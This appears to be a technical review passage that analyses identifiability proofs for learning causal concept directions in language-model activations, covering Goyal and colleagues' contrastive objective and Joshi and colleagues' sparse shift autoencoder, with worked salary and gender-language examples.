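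Finer classes can make the "yes" rule satisfy the assumption if the model's probabilities are graded. If each of the four combinations of gender and pay has its own range of probabilities, each forms its own class, and gender separates badly paid women from badly paid men. No single concept separates badly paid women from well-paid men, but the assumption doesn't require one to. Concepts that must act together to produce one change of behaviour can therefore still satisfy the assumption by separating other pairs of classes. But clustering the probabilities can't separate the three "no" combinations if the model gives them all exactly the same probability.

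Having more than two classes doesn't guarantee success either. Change the income example so that the model gives male lawyers the highest probability and treats female lawyers like male accountants. The four classes are now:

- high-earning men
- high-earning women and medium-earning men
- medium-earning women
- low earners

Changing either the gender or the occupation can move a male lawyer from the first class to the second. Either change can also move a text from the second class to the third, depending on the text. Moving from the first class to the third takes both changes, and only a change of occupation moves a text into or out of the class of low earners. Gender therefore doesn't qualify for any pair of classes, although it affects the model's answer for every medium and high earner. This could easily happen when researchers cluster by a single probability, because two concepts that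 both raise it can compensate for each other.

The necessary condition is also strict, because a single exception breaks it. If one lawyer's biography is near the bottom of the high range, changing "he" to "she" might move it into the range of medium-earning women, and occupation would then no longer qualify for that pair of classes. In a large collection of real biographies, the assumption more plausibly holds for most texts than for all of them.

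Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their sparsity assumption is hard to verify for a given model or data set. They take the concepts they found in a study of refusals as a sign that the assumption suits natural data. This evidence is weak because nobody knows the true concepts in that study.

### Whether the altered text exists

From the definition, Goyal and colleagues derive a corollary that they need for training. If concept r separates classes k and l, then some text in k and some text in l satisfy

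z̃ = z + δ

where the shift δ is zero everywhere except in position r. In other words, the data contain two texts that differ in one concept and in behaviour. They argue that if every pair of texts from the two classes differed in several concepts, the sufficient condition would fail, and if a pair did not differ at all, the necessary condition would fail.

The first half of this argument has a gap, because the sufficient condition specifies what M would return for an altered set of concept values but doesn't guarantee that any text has those values. Suppose that all the high earners in a collection are men and all the low earners are women. Replacing a male lawyer's occupation with a female painter's gives the concepts of a male painter, whom M classifies as a low earner. The sufficient condition therefore holds, but the collection contains no male painter, and every real pair from these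 two classes differs in both gender and occupation. The corollary also needs the assumption that the altered example exists.

The assumption is mild if a class includes every text that anyone could write, since someone could write a male painter's biography. But a method can learn only from the texts it is given, and these may not include one. Ahuja and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their learner is given each scene before and after a move. They also assume that the hidden factors can take any combination of values. Goyal and colleagues must find their pairs among unmatched texts, so they call them "pseudo" counterfactual pairs.

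In the income example, some combinations can be missing and each concept will still have at least one suitable pair, as long as none of the four classes is empty. A medium-earning man and a medium-earning woman differ only in gender. Every high earner has a counterpart of the same gender in one of the two medium classes, and the two differ only in occupation. These pairs are enough even if the high and low earners have no suitable pair between them.

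With more concepts, there is less reason to expect such luck. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) defines a condition, called factorized support, that would guarantee the altered example. Every combination of the values that the concepts can take individually must be possible, even if it is rare. In the paper's example, images of cows usually show grass and images of camels usually show sand, but a cow on sand is still possible. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) relies on a related condition called positivity or overlap, a standard assumption in causal inference from observational data.

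Factorized support allows strong correlations between concepts, but a finite data set cannot contain every combination of values once there are many concepts. Ten concepts with two values each have 1,024 combinations. Roth and colleagues therefore require only that every combination of values occur for each pair of concepts, which here means four combinations for each of 45 pairs, or 180 in total.

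That weaker condition is not enough for Goyal's corollary. For example, three binary concepts might occur only in the combinations (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Any two of the concepts then take all four possible pairs of values, as the weaker condition requires. But any two of the combinations differ in exactly two concepts, so no pair of texts differs in just one.

The corollary, however, requires less than full factorized support. With ten concepts, one text and ten altered versions, each changing a different concept, would supply a pair for every concept if each change also produced the right change of class. But a researcher who does not know the concepts cannot tell which versions are missing.

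Another problem is that the corollary holds at best approximately for graded concepts. If the model represents gender and occupation on continuous scales, two biographies will almost never have exactly the same value for either, so a finite collection can offer only near matches.

### How the choice of classes decides what can be found

Whether a concept qualifies depends on how the researcher divides the texts into classes. The table applies the definition to several divisions of the same biographies. The first row shows the original example.

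| Behaviour classes | Concepts that qualify |
|---|---|
| High; medium men; medium women; low | Gender and occupation |
| High; medium; low | Occupation |
| High and medium men together; medium women; low | Occupation |
| High and medium men together; medium women and low together | Neither |
| A separate class for each of the six combinations | Gender and occupation |

The method doesn't find gender in the second or third row, but for different reasons. In the second row, gender no longer affects the class, so the assumption holds if z contains only occupation, and the method needn't find anything else. In the third row, gender still affects the class because it determines where medium earners belong. But a female lawyer can also join the medium-earning women by changing occupation, so gender doesn't qualify and the assumption fails.

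Goyal and colleagues intend their method to ignore concepts that don't affect the chosen classes, but this can mislead an auditor. Someone who uses the three classes in the second row to check a model for gender bias will find no gender concept, even if the model assigns medium-earning women a much lower probability than medium-earning men.

Researchers have no neutral way to decide how fine the classes should be. Causal feature learning puts inputs in the same class only if their probabilities are equal, and a language model rarely gives two biographies exactly the same probability. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* that if every input has a distinct effect, this rule puts each one in its own class. In practice, researchers cluster inputs with similar probabilities, and with a common algorithm such as k-means, they choose the number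 of clusters.

Kinney and Watson argue that causes should be grouped according to the decision maker's goals. In an invented example, the probability of dying before fifty is 2.6% for people who smoke Marlboro, 2.4% for people who smoke other brands and 0.1% for non-smokers. Causal feature learning separates the two groups of smokers, though the difference between them is trivial for many purposes. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) likewise argues that a good clustering depends on the context and the aim, and that researchers should state what kind of clusters they need. For behaviour classes, a gap of two percentage points between men and women may therefore justify a separate class in a discrimination audit but not in a study of which occupations the model rates as well paid.

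The researcher must also choose the number of concepts, because the definition does not determine it. A single concept with four levels, the model's overall estimate of a person's income, would fit the four income classes equally well. Swapping that concept always moves a text to the other class, and no second concept could violate the necessary condition. Goyal and colleagues avoid this description by fixing d = 2 in advance for the income example.

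The number of classes limits the number of concepts. Two different concepts cannot separate the same pair of classes, because if one succeeds, the other fails its necessary condition. Four classes form six pairs, so the definition alone allows at most six concepts. Goyal and colleagues' proof requires more classes than concepts, which lowers this limit to three. In their study of refusals, they divide the probability of refusing into three ranges and look for two concepts, the most their proof allows.

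## The contrastive objective and the proof that it recovers the concepts

Goyal and colleagues search at the same time for the concepts and for pairs of texts that differ in one concept and in behaviour. They start with neither, though knowing either would let them work out the other. They train a small network that turns each activation into d numbers, using two losses. The first is low when the numbers predict the behaviour class, and the second is low when some texts from different classes differ in only one of the numbers.

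The proofs and training details here come from the manuscript that Goyal and colleagues submitted for review at NeurIPS 2025. They changed only commas in the abstract for the published proceedings, but they may have revised the proofs.

### The network and its two losses

The network takes the activation h from the language model's final layer and passes it through an encoder τ, which ends in a bottleneck of only d units. The output is the vector of learned concepts:

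ẑ = τ(h)

For text, the encoder has between 2 and 16 layers, each 64 to 512 units wide before the last. Because the encoder is nonlinear, an axis of ẑ need not correspond to one fixed direction in activation space. A single linear layer then predicts the class from ẑ. It has a weight vector q_c for each class and gives class c the probability

p̂(c | ẑ) = exp(q_c · ẑ) / Σ_k exp(q_k · ẑ)

The first loss is the usual one for classifiers, cross-entropy:

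prediction loss = − average over texts of log p̂(c | ẑ)

where c is the true class of each text. This loss makes the bottleneck keep whatever helps to predict the behaviour, but it cannot choose the axes, because rotated concepts predict equally well.

The second loss breaks the tie. For each pair of classes k and l, it uses a guessed shift δ̂_kl, a vector that is zero except in one position:

contrastive loss = min ‖ẑ′ − ẑ − δ̂_kl‖²

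where the minimum runs over texts with code ẑ in class k and texts with code ẑ′ in class l. The loss is zero as soon as one text from each class differ by exactly the guessed shift. All other texts in the two classes may differ in any way.

Goyal and colleagues also require the guessed shifts to span all d dimensions. Since each guess lies on one axis, every axis must be used for at least one pair of classes. The requirement comes from Ahuja and colleagues' work on scenes with moving balls. Without it, their encoder could map every scene to zero, guess a shift of zero for every move and score perfectly. In Goyal's method the prediction loss already rules out that solution, but without the requirement the network could still use the same axis for every pair of classes and leave the others unconstrained.

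*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) describes a version of ordinary contrastive learning in which each input comes with one positive example from its own group and a random sample of negative ones. The network learns to score the positive example highest. The scores are products of codes, so rotating the codes doesn't change them. Goyal's loss has no negative examples and compares texts from different groups. It depends only on whether the difference between their codes lies along an axis, regardless of its length, so a rotation can change the loss.

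### How training looks for a match

Comparing every pair of the 20,000 biographies would be slow, so for each text in class k, Goyal and colleagues sample five texts from class l, search over the d axes for the shift, and keep the candidate that fits best. The invented numbers below show this step for two concepts. Each row gives the difference between a candidate's code and the original text's code.

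| Candidate | Difference on axis 1 | Difference on axis 2 | Error for a shift of 2 along axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.25 |
| Second | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| Third | −1.7 | 2.0 | 2.89 |
| Fourth | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.62 |
| Fifth | −0.3 | 1.8 | 0.13 |

The second candidate has the lowest error, 0.05. No shift along axis 1 could bring the error below 3.24, so the search selects axis 2. Training then adjusts the encoder to reduce the remaining error, and the other four candidates do not affect this step.

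Training on text makes three passes over the data and took about 17 hours on four GPUs for the models with seven or eight billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues do not explain how a search that picks the best axis for each pair of classes also meets the span requirement.

### From class probabilities to an affine map

Theorem 1 states that minimising the prediction loss recovers the concepts up to an affine map. It assumes that the true class probabilities follow a log-linear rule with a weight vector w_c for each class:

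p(c | z) = exp(w_c · z) / Σ_k exp(w_k · z)

Goyal and colleagues motivate this rule by noting that a language model's final layer computes next-token scores linearly. Extending the rule from tokens to behaviour classes is a further assumption, because a class such as "medium-earning men" is a range of probabilities, not a token.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible encoder, the prediction loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Taking logarithms of both then gives, for every class c,

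q_c · ẑ = w_c · z + b

where b comes from the two sums in the denominators. It is the same for every class, but it varies from text to text. At this point the published argument stacks the equations for all the classes and solves for ẑ as though b were constant. If b depends on the text, the solution needn't be affine.

A small change repairs the step. Subtracting the equation for class 1 from the others cancels b, as Roeder and colleagues do in a general proof that also covers models such as GPT-2:

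(q_c − q_1) · ẑ = (w_c − w_1) · z, for c = 2, …, m

Now suppose that d of the differences w_c − w_1 are linearly independent. Put them in the rows of a square matrix W, and put the matching differences q_c − q_1 in the rows of a matrix Q. Then Qẑ = Wz, and W has an inverse, so

z = W⁻¹Qẑ

The true concepts are therefore a linear function of the learned ones. If the texts' values of z span all d dimensions, W⁻¹Q must also be invertible, and its inverse L gives ẑ = Lz. If each class has its own intercept, as is usual in linear layers, this becomes ẑ = Lz + b, where b is a constant vector.

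There must be more classes than concepts because the subtraction leaves m − 1 equations from m classes, and recovering d concepts takes at least d equations. With two concepts and two classes, the single equation fixes one weighted sum of z₁ and z₂, and the rest of ẑ can contain anything. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022), which Goyal and colleagues cite for the log-linear assumption, avoids this requirement. Its labels are answers to separate yes-or-no questions, each with its own probability, so there is no shared sum to cancel and d questions are enough.

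Even with enough classes, there may be too few independent equations. If three classes have the weight vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), both equations involve only z₁ + z₂, so they do not determine z₁ − z₂. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement for enough independent equations the diversity condition, and *All or None* (2024) gives a counterexample for models that violate it. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes it as requiring the final linear layer to be in some sense "full rank".

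Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild, because weight vectors that start out random almost never line up. Their argument covers the learned weights q_c, but in Goyal's setting the true weights w_c must also be diverse, and those depend on how the language model behaves.

The salary example can satisfy the condition. Let gender be −1 for women and 1 for men, and let occupation be −1, 0 or 1. The following weights, given in the order gender, occupation, make the correct class the most probable one for all six combinations:

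- high earners: (0, 2)
- low earners: (0, −2)
- medium-earning men: (1, 0)
- medium-earning women: (−1, 0)

Their differences point in more than one direction, so two concepts are recoverable if the class probabilities really follow this rule.

The refusal study is more doubtful, for a reason that Goyal and colleagues don't discuss. Its three classes are ranges of a single number, the probability of refusing. Suppose two concepts vary continuously and the class probabilities depend on the text only through this number. Texts with the same probability of refusing then form curves in the plane of z₁ and z₂, and every weighted sum (w_c − w_1) · z must stay constant along each curve. Two independent sums can't both stay constant along a curve, because together they determine the point. So the weight differences must all be parallel, and Theorem 1 can recover only one concept. The argument doesn't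 apply to concepts that take only a few separate values, since each combination of values can have its own probability.

### From one-axis shifts to separate concepts

Theorem 2 states that the two losses together recover the concepts up to permutation and scaling. Its proof relies mainly on Ahuja and colleagues' argument for the case where each change affects a single hidden factor.

Take concept r. By assumption it separates some pair of classes, and these classes contain two texts whose concepts differ only in position r, by some amount β:

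z′ = z + βe_r

Suppose that the search has matched these same two texts. Their learned codes then differ by the guessed shift, which has some size γ and lies on some axis s:

ẑ′ = ẑ + γe_s

By Theorem 1 the codes also satisfy ẑ′ − ẑ = L(z′ − z). Substituting both differences gives

γe_s = βLe_r

and Le_r is the r-th column of L. That column therefore equals (γ/β)e_s, with one non-zero entry. Repeating the step for every concept shows that each column has exactly one. Two columns can't have it in the same row, because L would not be invertible, so each learned concept matches one true concept.

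The span requirement matters more for Ahuja and colleagues, because it makes L invertible. In matrix form, L times the true shifts equals the guessed shifts, so if both sets of shifts span d dimensions, L can't have rank lower than d. Restricting each guess to one axis matters too. Ahuja and colleagues note that a learner whose guesses can cover p axes at a time can recover the factors only up to mixing within blocks of size p, even if every true move changes a single factor.

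### When the search matches the wrong texts

Unlike Ahuja's learner, Goyal's network has to find its own pairs, so it may match two texts that differ in several true concepts but on only one learned axis. Goyal and colleagues treat this case separately and try to show that it leads to a contradiction.

Goyal and colleagues start from a correct pair and suppose that the network has matched one of its texts with a wrong partner. They then construct another text by moving along a second concept until it agrees with a text from the other class on the learned axis s. These two texts have different behaviours but the same value on the axis that is supposed to separate their classes. The researchers take this to violate the necessary condition.

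This argument has two problems. First, the constructed text may not exist, or the move may take it out of its class. Second, the necessary condition limits what swapping one *true* concept can do, but it does not require every text in one class to differ from every text in the other on a *learned* axis, and neither loss enforces that.

An example shows that the gap matters. Suppose that the model represents both concepts in degrees:

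- Gender lies between 0.5 and 1 for men and between −1 and −0.5 for women.
- Occupation lies between 1 and 2 for high earners, between −0.2 and 0.2 for medium earners and between −2 and −1 for low earners.

The weights given above still make the correct class the most probable one, and both concepts still meet the definition. Now tilt the axes. Let a step along the first learned axis change gender by 1 and occupation by 0.2, and let a step along the second change gender by 0.2 and occupation by 1. Every pair of classes contains texts that differ along only one of these tilted axes:

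| Classes | Text from the first class | Text from the second class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium men, medium women | (0.75, 0.15) | (−0.75, −0.15) | (1.5, 0.3) |
| High, medium men | (0.8, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.2, 1) |
| High, medium women | (−0.6, 1.1) | (−0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 1) |
| Medium men, low | (0.8, −0.1) | (0.6, −1.1) | (0.2, 1) |
| Medium women, low | (−0.6, −0.1) | (−0.8, −1.1) | (0.2, 1) |
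| High, low | (1, 1) | (0.6, −1) | (0.4, 2) |

The contrastive loss is therefore zero for the tilted axes as well as for the true ones, and the guesses use both axes. The prediction loss is the same for every invertible L, so it doesn't rule out the tilted axes either. They also satisfy the stronger reading of the necessary condition, because texts from each pair of classes always differ on the tilted axis assigned to them. So Theorem 2, as stated, does not hold for concepts that vary by degrees within a class, and the axes can tilt further when the concepts vary more.

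With the six discrete combinations, the objective does identify the true axes, provided that Theorem 1 holds and the loss reaches zero for all six pairs of classes. Medium-earning men and women then differ only by (2, 0), which fixes the gender axis. High and low earners can differ by (0, 2), (2, 2) or (−2, 2), and high earners can differ from medium-earning men by (0, 1) or (−2, 1). The only direction common to both lists is a change in occupation alone, which fixes the occupation axis.

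This reasoning uses every pair of classes, whereas the proof requires only that each concept separate some pair. If every pair of texts drawn from two classes differs in at least two concepts, a loss that includes those classes will stay above zero even on the true axes, and minimizing it will push the encoder away from them.

### Classes that leave nothing to chance

The definition of a causal differentiating concept treats the class as a fixed function of the concepts, c = M(z), while the log-linear rule gives every class a probability above zero for every text. These two assumptions can't both hold exactly. If lawyers are always classed as high earners, the true probability of that class is 1, which no finite weights can produce. The prediction loss then keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum.

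Very large weights do not guarantee that Theorem 1 holds even approximately, as the discrete salary example shows. An encoder could record gender correctly for medium earners but reverse it for high and low earners, so that a female lawyer gets the code of a male one. Gender does not affect the class of high or low earners, so predictions can still be arbitrarily accurate. The contrastive loss stays at zero because each class contains the same set of codes as before. But no affine map can reverse gender at the top and bottom of the occupation scale and leave it unchanged in the middle. Steering along the first axis would make an accountant more male and a lawyer more female.

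Theorem 1 excludes this encoder only because gender always affects the class probabilities under the log-linear rule. Male and female lawyers then have slightly different chances of falling into each class, and a network that matches the probabilities exactly must record the difference. Fixed labels remove that information. An encoder may still learn the simpler coding, in which gender is encoded the same way for everyone, but that would be due to its training, not the theorem.

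Training on class labels can also discard such information. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which classifiers trained with cross-entropy eventually map all members of a class to nearly the same point and suppress the differences between them, such as gender among high earners.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves linear recovery from ordinary class labels under the different assumption that the hidden factors cluster around one vector for each class. That assumption fits a class such as "high earners" poorly, since its members divide into men and women.

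### What a sample of five changes

The tilted axes score zero when the minimum runs over all pairs of texts. Training uses a different quantity, the average error over texts in class k when each has only five possible partners. To see what this rewards, take the extreme case of one random partner. The average error is then

V_k + V_l + ‖μ_l − μ_k − δ̂_kl‖²

where μ_k is the average code of class k and V_k is the total variance of its codes. The last term is smallest when the *average* difference between the classes lies along one axis. This may help to explain why the method does well on synthetic data with continuous concepts, where the proof gives no guarantee. If occupation is distributed in the same way among medium-earning men and women, for example, their averages differ only in gender.

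The averages can also be misleading. If most high earners in a collection are men and most low earners are women, the two averages differ in both concepts, and the loss favours an axis that mixes them. Drawing more partners reduces this bias because a close match becomes more likely. Five draws include at least one woman 67% of the time if 20% of the lawyers in a collection are women, but only 23% of the time if 5% are.

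The number of concepts matters even more. With two binary concepts that are evenly split and independent, at least one of five candidate partners agrees on the other concept 97% of the time. With ten such concepts, a partner has to agree on the nine others, and the chance that at least one of the five does is about 1%. Goyal and colleagues test their method with at most three concepts, so their results do not show whether five candidates are enough for more than three.

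Averaging over all texts in class k also requires more than the definition guarantees. A female lawyer can't become a medium-earning man by changing her occupation alone, yet the loss penalises her code for having no counterpart among those men. One way to reduce the penalty is to encode less about the gender of high earners, which the deterministic labels allow.

Finally, the variance terms make the loss depend on scale. Halving every code and doubling the weights of the linear layer leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the contrastive loss to a quarter. The span requirement doesn't prevent this, because very small shifts can still span all the axes. Only a loss of exactly zero is unaffected by scale, but training rarely reaches it.

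### Choosing d and learning from finite data

Both theorems assume that the bottleneck has as many units as there are concepts. If it has too few, the shortage should show up in the prediction loss under the log-linear rule, because the encoder can't reproduce all the independent weighted sums. If it has too many, the equations no longer determine ẑ, and the extra coordinates can carry information that the linear layer ignores. The span requirement makes this worse, because some pair of classes must then use each surplus axis.

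With fixed labels, learning too few concepts can go unnoticed. When the classes are successive ranges of one probability, a single learned number can separate them as sharply as we like. The three refusal classes are ranges of this kind, so predicting them well is not evidence for two concepts.

The proofs also assume that the network reproduces the class probabilities exactly, which is never possible with finite data. Roeder and colleagues present evidence that the representations of separately trained networks come closer to matching, up to a linear map, as data, network size and training increase. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible prediction loss and still have entirely dissimilar representations. The paper also reports dissimilar representations in image classifiers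 that perform similarly well.

The trouble comes from events with tiny probabilities, which hardly affect the loss but can correspond to large changes in the codes. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove a bound for models that give every class at least some minimum probability p. If one model's prediction loss exceeds that of the true model by ε, the average squared difference between their logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) is at most

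4(log p)² ε / p

For p = 0.01 and an excess loss of only 0.001, the bound is about 8.5. This is loose, since a logit difference of 4.6 is enough to move even odds to 99 to 1. As the classes become deterministic, p approaches zero and the bound grows without limit.

Nielsen and colleagues found a partial remedy when training one network to imitate another. Matching the original network's logits preserved its linear structure better than matching its probabilities. Goyal's objective can't use this remedy with fixed class labels, because they correspond to infinite logits. A researcher would first have to replace the labels with graded probabilities.

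## Learning concept directions from differences between pairs of texts

Goyal's network searches for pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, and it can pair the wrong texts. Joshi and colleagues start with existing pairs and let several concepts differ within each pair. Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) uses no behaviour classes. Its only input is the difference between the two texts' activations, which it is trained to rebuild from as few concept changes as possible.

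Their example is a pair of descriptions, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The descriptions differ in three concepts (attractiveness, colour and texture) and share two (shape and type of object). The network gets no labels showing which concepts changed. Another pair might differ only in colour, or in shape and texture, and the network has to learn the separate directions from many such overlapping changes.

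### What subtraction removes

So far z has contained only the concepts that vary within the pairs. Now let u contain all the others, and let B be the matrix that maps them to activations. For the two texts in a pair,

h = Az + Bu
h̃ = Az̃ + Bu

and subtracting gives

h̃ − h = A(z̃ − z) = Aδ

Concepts that both texts in a pair share cancel in the difference, however many there are. These shared concepts can vary between pairs, so one pair can describe two frames and another two shoes.

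An autoencoder trained on whole activations has to encode every concept the model represents, and these probably far outnumber the n coordinates of an activation. The SSAE has to encode only the d concepts in z.

This advantage depends on how the pairs are formed, because a concept belongs to z if it changes in any pair. Joshi and colleagues suggest easily obtained pairs, such as sentences from Wikipedia articles or contrasting texts written by a language model. But two random sentences can differ in many ways, such as topic, tense and the people they name. Across a large collection of such pairs, almost every concept would change in at least one pair, and d could again exceed n. To avoid this, whoever forms the pairs has to keep most of the content fixed within each pair.

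### The constrained objective

Write Δh for h̃ − h. An encoder matrix W and a decoder matrix D, each with a constant vector, produce the learned concept shift δ̂ and the reconstruction:

δ̂ = W(Δh − b_dec) + b_enc
reconstruction = Dδ̂ + b_dec

Training solves the problem

minimise E‖Δh − (Dδ̂ + b_dec)‖² subject to E‖δ̂‖₀ ≤ β

where β is the average number of concept changes allowed per pair. Since the count jumps whenever an entry reaches zero, it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Joshi and colleagues therefore replace it with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries, and require E‖δ̂‖₁ ≤ β. In the experiments they also divide each pair's reconstruction error by the squared length of its difference, so that pairs far apart do not dominate.

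To enforce the bound, they introduce a multiplier μ ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian

reconstruction error + μ(E‖δ̂‖₁ − β)

Training adjusts the network to lower this quantity and adjusts the multiplier μ to raise it, so μ grows while the code exceeds the bound and falls while the code is within it. The constraint lets the researcher set the sparsity directly, whereas with an ordinary penalty the researcher fixes μ in advance and finds out how sparse the code is only after training.

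Joshi and colleagues also expect the constraint to reduce feature suppression, the tendency of an ℓ1 penalty to shrink features that are really active. This benefit is less certain because, when the solution lies on the bound, the constraint affects the network's weights exactly as a penalty of strength μ would.

The sum of sizes needs a fixed scale, so training resets every decoder column to length 1 after each step. Layer normalisation also centres and rescales each code separately, so the trained encoder is not quite the affine map that the theory describes.

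### Choosing the settings by agreement between runs

Reconstruction error cannot show whether β is right, because axes that mix concepts can reconstruct the differences perfectly. Joshi and colleagues instead use a procedure that Duan and colleagues proposed in 2019. For each combination of β and learning rate, they train five networks from different random starting points. For each of the ten pairs of networks, they match the learned dimensions as well as possible, ignoring order and sign, and average the correlations between matched dimensions. Among the settings that reconstruct the differences reasonably well, they prefer those with the highest median of these averages. For English–French word pairs, this led to a β of 0.1, measured as the average absolute size per coordinate of the code.

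If many mixtures satisfy the objective equally well, runs from different starting points should find different mixtures. High agreement between runs therefore suggests that the objective has one solution, but not that the solution is correct. In the earlier example of binary concepts that usually change together, every run could find the sum and difference axes instead of the directions of the individual concepts.

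*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines near-identifiability through this kind of stability and treats it as a minimum requirement for some applications. It also shows that two autoencoders can learn matching directions but produce different codes for the same input. Joshi and colleagues compare decoders, which contain only the directions, so their comparison does not show whether the codes match.

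### Four assumptions and two propositions

The guarantee rests on four assumptions.

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The columns of A are linearly independent, so there can be no more varying concepts than activation dimensions.
3. The concept shifts in the pairs span all d dimensions.
4. The shifts satisfy the coverage condition of the sparsity lemma, and for each set of changing concepts, the sizes of the changes have a joint density.

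Proposition 1 uses the first three and ignores sparsity. It states that minimising the reconstruction error recovers the concept shifts up to an invertible matrix. The argument is short if we leave out the constant vectors. A perfect solution exists, since the decoder can equal A and the encoder can undo it. Every optimal solution must then be perfect too, so

DWAδ = Aδ

for all shifts that occur. These span all d dimensions, which gives DWA = A. Let L = WA, a square matrix. If L turned some non-zero shift into zero, A = DL would do the same, and the second assumption rules that out. So L is invertible, and

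δ̂ = Lδ and D = AL⁻¹

Proposition 2 adds the fourth assumption and the constraint, with β set to the true average count E‖δ‖₀. The true concepts meet this bound and reconstruct perfectly, so every optimal solution still has zero error and Proposition 1 applies. The constraint then becomes E‖Lδ‖₀ ≤ E‖δ‖₀. By the lemma, L can only reorder and rescale the concepts.

The third assumption is redundant in Proposition 2 because every concept in z changes in some pairs, and a joint density prevents the changes from being confined to a smaller subspace.

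If every pair makes the same change by the same amount, the constant vector b_dec can reproduce the difference alone, and the data don't determine D. The density condition excludes this case. But every pair in the English–French data goes from English to French, so if the size of the change hardly varies, b_dec can absorb most of it. The decoder column then has to be learned from the small variation that remains.

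### From decoder columns to steering vectors

The k-th decoder column is De_k = AL⁻¹e_k. Under Proposition 2, L⁻¹e_k has a single non-zero entry, say s in position j, so the column equals s·a_j. Adding λ times this column to an activation gives

h + λDe_k = A(z + λs·e_j) + Bu

which changes concept j and nothing else. Under Proposition 1 alone, the same step could change every varying concept.

The method does not determine which concept j stands for, or the size or sign of s. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding different multiples of the column to an activation and inferring the concept from the text the model then generates.

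Averaging the differences, as contrastive methods do, would not give these vectors, because the average of Aδ is A·E[δ], which points along a single column of A only if all the other changes average to zero. For example, if colour and texture tend to change in the same direction, the average mixes them.

The encoder has no comparable guarantee for single texts. Training determines W only on vectors of the form Aδ. Applied to a whole activation, it gives

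Wh = Lz + WBu

and the second term can be anything. An SSAE can thus estimate how a concept differs between two texts and provide a vector for changing it, but the theory does not say that it can read the concept's value from one text. Goyal's nonlinear encoder has the opposite strength, since it assigns concept values to single texts but need not provide a fixed vector for changing them.

### The unknown sparsity level and the wider code

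In practice nobody knows E‖δ‖₀, but β can exceed it somewhat without allowing mixed axes. Suppose two concepts change by continuous amounts, with both changing in half the pairs and each changing alone in a quarter. The true axes then need 1.5 changes per pair on average. A solution with one pure and one mixed axis needs 1.75, and one with two mixed axes needs 2. Any β of at least 1.5 but below 1.75 therefore allows only the true axes. A smaller β makes perfect reconstruction impossible, and a β of 2 or more allows any mixture.

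The ℓ1 bound lacks this margin, because the sum changes gradually as the axes tilt. If β is slightly larger than the sum for the true axes, slightly tilted axes also satisfy the bound and reconstruct just as well.

Joshi and colleagues prove their result for a code with exactly d coordinates, one for each concept, but a researcher who doesn't know the concepts won't know d. In their experiments with language models, they make the code as wide as the activation. The extra width would do no harm if the sparsity constraint counted nonzero coordinates exactly and β were set correctly. Perfect reconstruction requires d of the learned coordinates to form an invertible mixture of the concepts. By the lemma, these d coordinates use up the whole allowance of nonzero values, so they must be the true concepts, and all other coordinates must stay at zero. The decoder would then contain d correct columns,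 and the rest would be arbitrary.

The arbitrary columns would differ between runs, which may partly explain why agreement between runs falls considerably with wider codes. Joshi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute this drop to mixing. Another problem is that the ℓ1 bound allows two columns to point in the same direction and split a change between them, since the two halves add up to the same sum as the whole.

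A large width is riskier when data are scarce. The generated data sets contain only about 100 to 200 word pairs, while an activation typically has a thousand coordinates or more. Real word pairs also differ in small ways that no short list of concepts captures, so their differences are probably linearly independent. A linear encoder can then give each pair its own coordinate, with that pair's difference, scaled to length 1, as the decoder column. This reconstructs each difference perfectly from a single coordinate. No other perfect solution has a smaller ℓ1 sum, because when the columns have length 1, the sum can't be less than the length of the difference.

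This solution just memorises the pairs, and the objective does not prevent it. Successful steering would not rule it out either, because if every pair changes only the language, each memorised difference is itself a rough steering vector for language.

### Discrete concepts

Many of the concepts in the experiments take only a few values. Joshi and colleagues themselves give finite sets of shifts as an example that violates their fourth assumption. Their data on gender and language show how this can matter. A third of the word pairs change only gender, a third change only language and a third change both. The paper prints four examples of the last kind:

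- "Duc" and "Duchess"
- "Widow" and "Veuf"
- "Taureau" and "Cow"
- "Hen" and "Coq"

In all four pairs, the French word is masculine and the English word is feminine. Suppose gender is 1 for feminine and 0 for masculine, and language is 1 for French and 0 for English. Going from the English word to the French one then raises language by 1 and lowers gender by 1, so their sum stays fixed. If this sum replaces the language axis, a pair that changes only gender changes two coordinates, and the other two kinds of pair change one each. The average number of changed coordinates is 4/3, the same as on the true axes. If the remaining pairs follow the same pattern and the model represents both concepts as binary, we can't use this count to distinguish the two solutions.

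The ℓ1 sum may do better than the count here. If the directions for gender and language are perpendicular and equally long, the average sum, in units of that length, is 1.33 on the true axes and about 1.61 on the alternative ones. Graded values in the model could also break the tie.

A concept with more than two values may not correspond to a single direction. In the frame example, a change from pink to grey counts as one change in colour, but there is no reason to expect a model to arrange all colours along a line. In an earlier version of their paper, Joshi and colleagues used phrases such as "purple toroidal shoe", with ten possible values each for shape, colour and object. They treated every contrast between two values as a separate concept, which gave 45 concepts for each attribute and 135 in total.

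Under the linear hypothesis these contrasts cannot be independent, because the change from red to green is the change from red to blue plus the change from blue to green. The differences between ten colour vectors span at most nine dimensions, so the 135 contrasts span at most 27, which violates the second assumption. Treating each colour as its own yes-or-no concept does not help, because every change of colour then switches one concept off and another on, and the two changes always sum to zero. The earlier version of the paper acknowledges that categorical concepts need to be treated better than binary contrasts allow.

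### Pairs made for a known concept

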